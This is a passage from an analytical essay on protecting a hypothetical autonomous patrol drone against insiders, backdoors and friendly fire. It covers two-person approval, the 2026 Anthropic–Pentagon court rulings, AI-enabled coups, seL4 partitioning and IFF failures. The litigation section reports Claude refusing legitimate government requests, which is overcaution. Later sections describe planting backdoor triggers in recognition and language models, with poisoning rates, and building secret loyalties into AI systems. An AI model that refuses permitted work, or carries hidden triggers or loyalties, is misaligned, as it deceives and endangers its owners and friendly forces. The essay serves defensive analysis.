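A more ordinary problem is that the second person approves requests without reading them. If a busy officer does this nine times out of ten, a single corrupt colleague will usually succeed. The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons is meant to prevent this by requiring each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. In the drone unit, the second approver should see the new area on a map with the known friendly positions and should be able to refuse without justifying the refusal to a superior.

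The unit could choose approvers from different places and reporting lines and give them separate terminals. It could also issue duress codes, which look like approvals to a captor but make the drones keep their old settings and raise an alarm. Duress codes are only a partial remedy, because a captor who knows about them will also threaten the approver against using one.

The availability figures also depend on the approvers being independent. If all three rely on one radio link that works 95 percent of the time, the unit can't get approval more than 95 percent of the time, and adding approvers on the same link won't raise that limit. Spreading the approvers over several links helps against both jamming and capture.

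### Logs that show tampering

Two-person approval makes a false order harder to issue. A log helps investigators find out who issued one, as long as the culprit can't edit it.

Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a short fingerprint of the previous entry, computed with a function such as SHA-256. Suppose entry 40 records that a planner moved the boundary at 00:30. If the planner later changes the time or the name, the fingerprint of entry 40 no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. To hide the change, the planner would have to rewrite entry 41, which would create a mismatch with entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

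An administrator who controls the whole log could do that. To guard against this, the unit can send the latest fingerprint every ten minutes to an office that the administrator can't reach. If anyone rewrites an entry from before the last transmission, the new fingerprint won't match the office's copy.

A log records only the changes that pass through it. If the maintenance laptop can write to a drone's memory directly, a technician may leave no trace, and the unit would need to compare the settings on each drone with the last approved version. A log also does little to protect the first troops the drones fire on. After an attack, it is mainly useful for showing which drones received the false order, so that the owner can return the others to service sooner. It may also deter some insiders, although probably not one who expects to flee the country soon afterwards.

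### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A military can't make a supplier's whole staff follow its internal rules, and it may depend on the supplier for years. In 2026 two American courts considered how much control the AI company Anthropic kept over the models it had supplied to the Department of War.

The D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) didn't involve a fielded autonomous weapon, but the court noted that a military could deploy Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, to identify a target, decide that it meets the criteria for engagement and launch a strike. A supplier that could change the model during such a mission could change what the weapon attacks.

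The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. The military had used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn it asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do.

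On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he signed the designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, made the written case for it in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a court declaration two weeks later, he called it "reasonably likely" that its leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation.

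Michael had some reasons for concern. He said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to request an exception to one of its two restrictions, which would be unworkable in a fast battle. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, it had told the department that it did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

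Anthropic replied that it couldn't do what Michael feared. Once it hands the model over to the department or a contractor, it can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The delivered model doesn't change by itself. For any update, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies would test before approving it. Axios reported that the company told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

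The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its argument. In a further declaration on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim of interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government was telling Judge Lin that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update and that access to deployed models was not the government's true concern.

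### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Hegseth had used two laws, and the one before Lin defined a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She held that this referred to covert acts, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary. She observed that many suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, and found no reason in the record to think that Anthropic would. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper hearing. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The department remained free to buy its AI from other companies.

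Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and had supported the government in the appeals court.

That court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation under this law, whatever the motive. The majority said it had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

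Although Anthropic had no kill switch, the majority reasoned that the military can't use the same version of Claude forever and that Anthropic shapes each new one. In Katsas's words, the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court worried a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

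One of the refusals the government relied on occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. It involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This makes the refusal weaker evidence about Claude Gov, but it still shows that a supplier's training can unexpectedly block a legitimate user.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The National Law Review wrote that under this reading, the government could treat any developer who can push software updates as a risk.

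Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, noted that such petitions usually fail but thought this one had better prospects than most. Until a court decides otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, and the California injunction against the other designation remains in force.

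The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to change a model that the military is already running. The evidence favours Anthropic on the original claim from March. The government is right that a supplier can influence what the next version will do through updates, but so can every company that trains a model for a weapon, including any replacement for Anthropic.

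Whether a supplier delivers a copy of its model or runs it as a live service matters more to a weapon's owner than the supplier's politics. If the recognition model runs on the drone and the supplier has no connection to it, the supplier can change it after delivery only by providing a new version. The owner can test that version and keep using the old one until the new one passes. Tests may miss a backdoor or a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, so the owner of an important weapon should also have a second supplier ready. If the weapon depends on a model that runs on the supplier's computers, none of these safeguards work, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model at any moment.

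Anthropic's restrictions were also public. A buyer who can read a restriction in the contract can plan around it or go elsewhere, but may discover a hidden one only in battle. Katsas still had a point about consequences, because if an air defence system doesn't fire at an incoming missile, the crew is in the same danger whether or not the supplier meant well.

### When the commander is the insider

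The person at the top of the chain of command can also misuse a weapon, and checking who sent an order cannot prevent this because the sender is the rightful commander. This risk remains even if the appeals ruling means, as Michael said in welcoming it, that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to seize power. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers could refuse, whereas a drone would carry out an order once it had verified the signature. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

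The report describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state might openly insist on military systems that obey one person. Developers might use a backdoor to give a system a secret loyalty. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan the coup. Coup plotters wouldn't need to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside.

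The argument is based on history and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and no coup of this kind has taken place. Today's patrol drones couldn't hold a capital city. They need people to fuel, repair and launch them, and any of those people could refuse. The argument becomes stronger as machines take over more of that work. The recommendations include building rules against helping with a coup into the systems and having independent auditors check them for secret loyalties.

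Suppose the drone unit's commander joins a coup and wants to attack a loyal brigade on the west bank. The makers' rule against firing on a vehicle that answers an IFF challenge would protect the brigade as long as its codes were on the drones' list. The commander would therefore first remove those codes, which the commander's key allows. If removing a friendly unit's codes also required a signature from a joint office that reports to a different superior, the commander would need an accomplice there.

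That office would sometimes have to act quickly. If the enemy captured some of the brigade's vehicles with their transponders working, the drones would go on sparing them until somebody revoked the codes. The office might let a commander acting alone revoke a few vehicles' codes for an hour, but require the second signature to revoke a whole brigade's.

The operators are another check, because each can set the ten drones on one console to weapons hold. This restores some of the protection that soldiers used to provide by refusing to fire. But the commander could loosen the permission again if one signature were enough, so two-person approval has to apply to commanders too, and the second approver can't be someone the commander can dismiss.

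A supplier could also build in a refusal, such as training the software never to attack its own country's parliament, which no general could override. The report on coups and the government's case against Anthropic conflict here, because a company able to block a coup may also be able to block a lawful operation it dislikes. It would be better if the law set such limits and both the legislature and the military could inspect how the supplier had implemented them. The supplier would then be applying a public rule, and the government would know in advance when the weapon would refuse.

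None of this settles who is entitled to give orders if the state splits. Two generals might each have a valid key and call the other a traitor. A drone can count signatures and check them against a list, but it can't determine which general is the lawful commander. The safest setting in that case is probably weapons hold until the joint office and a second approver agree, although this would leave the strip undefended if a foreign enemy attacked during the dispute.

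## Protecting the onboard software and trained models

Signatures and two-person approval protect the patrol drone's settings only if the program that checks them is genuine. If someone replaces that program, the drone can fire on the west bank even though every stored setting is still correct.

The trained model that recognises vehicles needs protection too. Tampering with it is harder to detect, because it consists of millions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

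### Starting and updating the drone

Secure start-up is a chain of checks. When the drone powers on, its processor runs a small program permanently stored in the chip, along with the means to verify the manufacturer's signature. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the operating system, which checks the fire-control program and the recognition model. If any check fails, the drone should stay unarmed and report the failure. The chain has to include the model, because otherwise a technician with the maintenance laptop could swap the model file and the drone would start normally.

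These checks cover only what is stored on the drone at power-on. An attacker who exploits a flaw by radio can still alter the program while it runs, although a restart should restore the approved version.

Updates need the same signature check before the drone installs them. This check limits what an intruder can do from a distribution server, like the one hackers reportedly entered in July 2025, as long as the manufacturer keeps the signing key off that server. The drone should also accept updates only when it is on the ground and unarmed, and keep the previous version in case the installation fails.

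Old versions of the software are a problem because their signatures remain valid. Suppose version 7 fixes a flaw in version 6. An enemy with access to the drone's update port could reinstall the genuine version 6 and then exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the drone can keep a hardware counter that only goes up. Once the counter reaches 7, the drone rejects every earlier version.

The counter also blocks rollbacks that the unit wants. If version 7 turns out to misidentify vehicles in snow, the unit can't go back to version 6, and the manufacturer has to repair the old software and release it as version 8. The unit could wait a week before raising the counter, but its drones would accept the flawed version 6 during that week.

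### Separating fire control from everything else

Even genuine, up-to-date software has flaws. The camera and radio programs are large, and often much of their code comes from other companies. On many systems, an attacker who breaks into one program can reach the rest. The fire-control program should therefore run in its own partition, an isolated part of the computer that exchanges only a few kinds of message with other partitions.

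DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The main test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 a red team broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the break-in took less than an hour and used weaknesses in components from other companies.

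Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and passes commands to a separate flight computer. They first moved all the software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one. This let them divide the software into partitions, though it added no security by itself. They rewrote the parts that handled communication, encryption and mission commands in a programming language that prevents common memory errors. They left the camera software unchanged in its own partition.

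A microkernel called seL4 kept the partitions apart. It is the small core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. It has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for its developers to prove mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the code meets its specification. They also proved that a program in one partition can't change data in another unless the system's access rules allow it.

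### What the red team could and couldn't do

The red team had far more help than most attackers get. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members had the source code and documentation and attended design meetings. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they tried for six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave them full administrator rights in the camera partition, but they could neither get out of it nor disrupt the rest of the aircraft.

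In February 2017 the team repeated the experiment in flight, with pilots on board. A USB device carried a virus that tried to spread through the mission computer, while altered camera software tried to change the helicopter's route. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

The test of the camera partition is the most useful part of this evidence because it shows what happens after a break-in. An owner can't expect to find every flaw in a camera program, but can try to keep those flaws from harming the fire-control program. DARPA says the red team was mathematically guaranteed to be unable to leave the partition. That guarantee comes from the seL4 proof, which covered only part of the helicopter's software.

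| Part | What supported its security | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proofs that the code matches its specification and keeps partitions apart | Leaks through the timing of operations, and faults in the hardware |
| Links between components | Proofs for one type of link | Other types of link |
| Rewritten mission software | A language that prevents many memory errors | Whether the software always makes the right decision |
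| Encryption | An assumption that it was strong and correctly written | Whether the assumption was true |
| Flight computer | Separation from the outside world by the mission computer | Flaws in its commercial operating system, which nobody had verified |
| Camera software | Its confinement to one partition | Almost everything else about it |

The designers also assumed that an authorised user could order anything, including a crash. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over such a user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly points out that the HACMS quadcopter's guarantee on incoming messages protected it only from malformed ones. Stopping a correctly formed order to attack friendly troops would require other defences, such as the two-person approval and fixed limits in the drone unit.

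### From one helicopter to a fleet

The Little Bird was a research aircraft, and it is still unclear whether ordinary weapons programmes can afford the same methods. DARPA has applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In June 2025 it announced that the Air Force would use them on the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone already in service. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that each such project should last about 24 months and measure the cost, time and expertise required.

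The Assured Micropatching programme repairs software whose source code is no longer available, and the Army tried it on a light vehicle in 2024. Another programme, PROVERS, aims to make mathematical proof methods usable by engineers who don't specialise in them. As part of PROVERS, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, in a partition on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission on real hardware.

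*CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, an Army article by Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), cites a DARPA estimate that broad use of such methods could eliminate 80 to 90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. This is a forecast from the agency that sponsors the work. The smaller projects DARPA plans may provide better evidence. According to its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, a red team would attack each system before and after engineers apply the tools.

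Mills and colleagues add that neural networks give adversaries new ways to attack. On the patrol drone, a verified partition would stop hacked camera software from rewriting the permitted area. But the fire-control program still has to act on the label that the recognition model gives each vehicle. It can reject a target outside the area by comparing two sets of coordinates, but it has no independent way to check whether a vehicle is really an enemy model B.

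### A backdoor in the recognition model

A recognition model learns from images that people have labelled. If an attacker adds images of friendly vehicles with a certain marking and labels them as enemy, the model may learn to classify vehicles with that marking as enemy. It still works normally on vehicles without the marking, so it passes tests that include only those vehicles.

On the patrol drone, such a backdoor might make the software identify any model C vehicle with a yellow panel on its roof as model B. Only the drone's own side drives model C, and the target list correctly leaves it out. Suppose a convoy of model C vehicles with these panels drives through the strip at 01:00 with its transponders off. The drone fires, even though the area, the time and the list of enemy models are all as the commander ordered. If the transponders were on, the IFF check would stop the drone from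 firing, because that check doesn't depend on the camera.

The attacker needs a trigger that will be on the right vehicles at the right time. A marking that friendly troops already use is ideal, since nobody has to go near the convoy to place it. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, gives a similar example in which a model that tells soldiers from civilians labels anyone with a military patch as a civilian. That would protect enemy soldiers from a weapon, whereas the yellow panel turns the weapon on its owners.

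A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary object. *DETOUR* (2026) used a mug, and the backdoor worked when the mug was seen from different viewpoints and at different sizes and positions in the image.

### How hard it is to plant one

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested data poisoning on military images. They collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a small patch on some of the training images, changed the labels to "military truck", and trained two widely used types of object detector.

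The attack worked poorly. With 20 percent of the training images poisoned, the patch produced the wrong label at most 10 percent of the time. The highest success rate was 39.4 percent with 30 percent poisoned, and 52.2 percent with 40 percent poisoned. By then the detector's score on clean images, which combines missed objects and false detections, had dropped from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100. The detector also mislabelled many vehicles that had no patch, so the patch probably didn't cause some of the apparent successes. An army that tested such a model would likely reject it.

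An attacker who controls the training can do much better. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, changed the training procedure as well as the data. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, three types of detector gave 97 to 99 percent of the marked objects the attacker's label. Two lost about one point of accuracy on clean images, and the third lost almost six.

Dunnett and colleagues also checked whether the detector still reported the correct label alongside the false one. It reported both for 45 to 76 percent of the marked objects under an earlier attack, but for no more than about 3 percent under theirs. A cautious weapon designer could forbid fire at any object with two conflicting labels, but that rule would stop few shots under the newer attack, though it would stop many under the earlier one.

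The backdoor was less reliable in physical tests than in digital ones. On photographs of real traffic signs with a physical marker, the false label appeared in 67 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the detector and the marker's position, and the true label often appeared as well. Nobody has published the same test on armoured vehicles seen from a drone at night, but a backdoor that works two times in three would be enough to destroy much of a convoy.

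The gap between the two studies means that a company that trains the model is a more serious risk to the drone's owner than a stranger who slips pictures into a public dataset. The owner can reduce this risk by training the final model itself, but this helps less if the owner starts from a model somebody else has trained, as many developers do to save time. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, most of the backdoors survived.

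### Why 250 documents may not mean 250 photographs

The TNO experiment suggests that an attacker needs to control a large share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests otherwise. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and used far more text to train the larger ones.

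The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team retrained an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

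This result only partly applies to weapons. Producing gibberish or obeying a request is a different task from finding a vehicle in an image and giving it one particular wrong label. Language models also learn from vast amounts of public text that anyone can add to, while an army may take many of its own pictures. But the two studies don't contradict each other. Forty percent of TNO's collection is fewer than 600 images, not far from 250 documents. Liezenga and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images but not the size of the collection, so their experiment can't show how many poisoned images an attacker would need in a much larger collection.

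Until someone runs that experiment, the owner shouldn't count on a large dataset for protection. The finding applies more directly to a weapon that uses a language model to interpret reports or choose targets.

Later training may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German, and it slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they couldn't explain the pattern.

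### Looking for the backdoor

The largest effort to detect backdoors was IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods and results. Evaluators trained many models, planted backdoors in some and kept the test models secret. Competing teams submitted programs that had to identify the models with backdoors.

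Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's learned numbers. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer on many different images. If a small pattern does this very reliably, somebody probably planted it. The search takes much more computing than weight analysis and can miss large or variable triggers.

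The programme scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. On object-detection models, which are closest to what a drone uses, the best scores were 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in a harder round in 2023.

These scores are good, but they don't establish whether a particular model is safe. As an illustration, suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, which is roughly what a score of 0.96 can mean. The scanner would flag nine backdoored models and 99 clean ones, and miss one backdoored model. A flag would be a reason to investigate, since only one in 12 flagged models would have a backdoor. A clean result would lower the risk of a backdoor from 1 percent to about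 0.1 percent.

Some of the false alarms come from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model has learned by itself and a scanner can mistake for planted triggers. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may use the grass to recognise them. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger, so the weapon's owner should treat it as a defect and repair it.

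Less reliable backdoors can be harder to find. Four teams' detectors scored perfectly on a set of language models whose backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time. On a small set with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, the drop was small. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor to avoid detection, because 50 drones that misidentify a convoy half the time could still do great damage.

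Testers can also search the training images. Liezenga and colleagues trained a program to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs. It reconstructs unfamiliar patches badly, so a large error reveals them. On the military images, the program scored 0.941 on the same scale. Because it detects patches that look out of place, it would probably miss an everyday object or a genuine unit marking. A buyer who receives only the finished model can't use this method, because it requires the training images.

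Removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be certain that it is gone. An owner who finds one is safest discarding the model and training another from trusted data and starting models.

### How fast to update

Slow updates leave known flaws open. DARPA says testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon wants to move faster, and its instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction encourages developers to use AI but treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-written change to functions critical for security or safety.

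Every update also gives an attacker a chance to deliver malicious software to the whole fleet. Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, and one serious flaw turns up each year. Each month the flaw remains unpatched, the enemy has a 1 percent chance of using it. The table compares a unit that updates its 50 drones once a year, leaving the flaw unpatched for 12 months, with one that updates monthly. All figures are illustrative.

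| Policy | Average drones taken over per year, if the flaw exposes two | If the flaw exposes all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly updates | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| Monthly updates | 0.62 | 1.1 |
| Monthly updates, with a trial on five drones first | 0.08 | 0.56 |

If an attacker can exploit the flaw only on a drone within reach, frequent updates do more harm than good in this example, because a malicious update reaches all 50 drones. If the attacker can exploit it by radio across the whole unit, frequent updates are much better because they repair the flaw sooner. Trying each update on a few drones first helps in both cases, but the figures in the last row apply only if the trial exposes the malicious update. A backdoor triggered by a yellow panel would go undetected unless the trial happened to include such a panel.

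Partitions let the owner update some software more often than the rest. The unit can patch camera and radio software every month, since faults in a bad version should stay within its partition. The fire-control program and seL4 should be small enough to verify thoroughly and should change rarely. More than one organisation should check each new version of them.

Recognition models don't clearly belong to either group. They need frequent changes because the enemy repaints its vehicles and fields new ones, but a bad version can cause the drone to fire on friendly forces. If a new model labels more vehicles as hostile than the old one did, it loosens the firing permission even though no setting has changed, so it should need the same two approvals as any other loosening order. Before signing, the approvers could have both models label the same recent photographs of the army's own vehicles, with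 their current markings, and examine every vehicle that only the new model labels hostile.

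## Protecting friendly forces after the permission has been changed

Suppose the two approvers miss a hidden trigger in the recognition model, or a thief steals both of their keys. The patrol drones then take off with a permission that no commander intended, while a friendly column is driving towards the river. A check that recognises friendly forces, an alarm that reveals the change, or a command that stops the drones could still save the column, but only if the attacker hasn't disabled it too.

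On the drone described so far, the fire-control program sends the IFF challenge, reads the answer and decides whether to shoot, so an attacker who replaces the program could easily make it ignore the answer. The same program would carry out a stop order and report the settings in force, so operators could not rely on those safeguards either.

### A guard with its own hardware

The drone's makers could put a second, much simpler device between the fire-control computer and the weapon. This guard, which is hypothetical like the drone, has its own processor, clock, radio receiver and IFF equipment. The computer and the guard must both close the firing circuit before the weapon can fire, so the guard can block a shot that the computer orders. An attacker who took over only the guard could disarm the drone but couldn't make it fire.

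The fire-control computer and the guard need separate makers, keys and update routes. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over each device in a given year. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If the attacker gets in through a server that updates both devices, the chance stays close to 1 in 100.

They should also have separate power supplies. In 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado whose crew never knew their IFF had stopped working. According to a 2004 press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a power failure had also disabled the cockpit light that should have warned them.

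### What an IFF reply proves

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* explains that in IFF for aircraft, a ground station polls an aircraft and its transponder responds with codes. In an encrypted system, the station and transponder share a secret key loaded in advance. The transponder uses the key to compute a reply to each new challenge, so an enemy can't work out the reply without the key or reuse an old recorded one.

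Although a correct reply to an IFF query is good evidence that a target is friendly, the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile. Civilians don't reply, and neither do friendly forces who are behind a hill or whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's key. If the weapon's own IFF equipment fails, it gets no replies from anyone, including friendly forces whose transponders are working.

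Suppose, for illustration, that friendly vehicles answer 98 percent of IFF challenges and the drones treat silence as hostile. In 500 encounters, the drones would wrongly fire on 10 friendly vehicles if nothing else stopped them. Under the approved settings, the target list, permitted area and time window would protect some of those 10. After a takeover that loosens all three, the IFF reply may be the only protection left.

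Repeating the challenge prevents only some of these mistakes, because a vehicle with a dead transponder cannot answer any of the challenges. If dead transponders cause half of the missing replies, five vehicles could still be shot by mistake. Three challenges would almost eliminate the wrongful shots if every missing reply were independent of the others.

Silence is even weaker evidence that an object is hostile when most of the traffic is friendly. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If the transponder had been silent on 2 percent of those sorties, there would have been 820 silent friendly flights and nine missiles. An object known only to be silent would then have had a 99 percent chance of being friendly.

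For this reason, a target's silence shouldn't be enough to permit fire. The guard should also require positive evidence that the target is an enemy, or a person's approval. If a second check mistakes one silent friend in ten for an enemy, the 10 wrongful shots fall to one, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to broken transponders. However, some real enemies will get through because the second check can't confirm them.

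### Why small units stay quiet

Many small ground units have no transponder, and those that do may not want to use it. Its reply is a radio transmission, which an enemy with direction-finding equipment can use to locate the unit and target it with artillery. For scouts in hiding, enemy artillery may be a greater danger than their own side's drones. A rule that treats failure to reply as hostile therefore puts the most risk on soldiers who have the strongest reasons to stay silent.

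Transponders can reduce the danger by answering only encrypted challenges, with a short, weak signal. But the scouts can't know who will be listening, so they need some protection that doesn't depend on transmitting near the enemy.

### Position reports and no-fire areas

Friendly units could instead report their positions over a data network, and the guard could block shots near them. The reports need signatures, or the enemy could protect its own vehicles by reporting them as friends.

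These reports go out of date quickly. A column driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in a minute, so a minute after its last report it could be anywhere in a circle of that radius. A ban on firing into that circle would cover about 8 percent of the six-by-three-kilometre strip the drone patrols. If the last report were five minutes old, the radius would be 3.3 kilometres, and a circle centred on the middle of the strip would cover nearly all of it.

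If the drone stores reports of every friendly position, an enemy who captures it could use them to attack those positions. The guard should store only the outlines of nearby areas where it must block fire, omit the names of the units, and erase each outline when it expires.

Troops inside a fixed no-fire area don't have to transmit anything to be protected by it. Before take-off, the unit could load the west bank into the guard as a no-fire area. If an attacker then moved the edge of the permitted area across the river, the fire-control program would accept the company parked there as a target, but the guard would still block the shot. Headquarters could protect the scouts in the same way, using the route agreed on before they left.

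A no-fire area fails if the guard can't determine the drone's position. The guard therefore needs a way to check that position without satellite navigation, such as sensors that track the drone's movement from its launch point. The enemy may also discover a permanent no-fire area and shelter in it.

Neither method protects friendly forces that don't announce themselves. On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near the Mexican border in Texas. The military described the drone as "seemingly threatening", the Associated Press reported (Funk and Toropin, 2026). According to DroneXL (2026), it belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, which hadn't told the Pentagon about the flight.

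### Patriot's wrong labels

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that several checks can fail together without anyone attacking them. Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft because they were mislabelled. A British Tornado was labelled an "anti-radiation missile", and a US Navy F/A-18 was labelled a "tactical ballistic missile". The limit on target types was correct, but the wrong labels bypassed it, much as a backdoor in a recognition model would. Earlier tests had revealed the labelling problem, but the operators' training never covered it.

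The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* reports that the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the British board of inquiry found the immediate cause of the accident was misidentification by a battery following its self-defence rules. The failure of the aircraft's IFF contributed. FlightGlobal (2004) lists the criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as other key factors. It also reports that the battery was operating autonomously because of its communications equipment, so the crew had less outside information to help them question how the aircraft had been classified.

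In the F/A-18 shootdown, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Extra reviewers add little protection if they all rely on similar equipment and training.

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system, Mode IV, "performed very poorly". The system had done badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board reckoned that about 60 Patriot units watching so many flights could have had millions of encounters, enough for even very rare failures to kill someone. It recommended repairing Mode IV, giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor could have protected the Tornado even if its transponder was dead, as long as the battery knew about the corridor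 and the pilot stayed inside it.

### The USS Gettysburg

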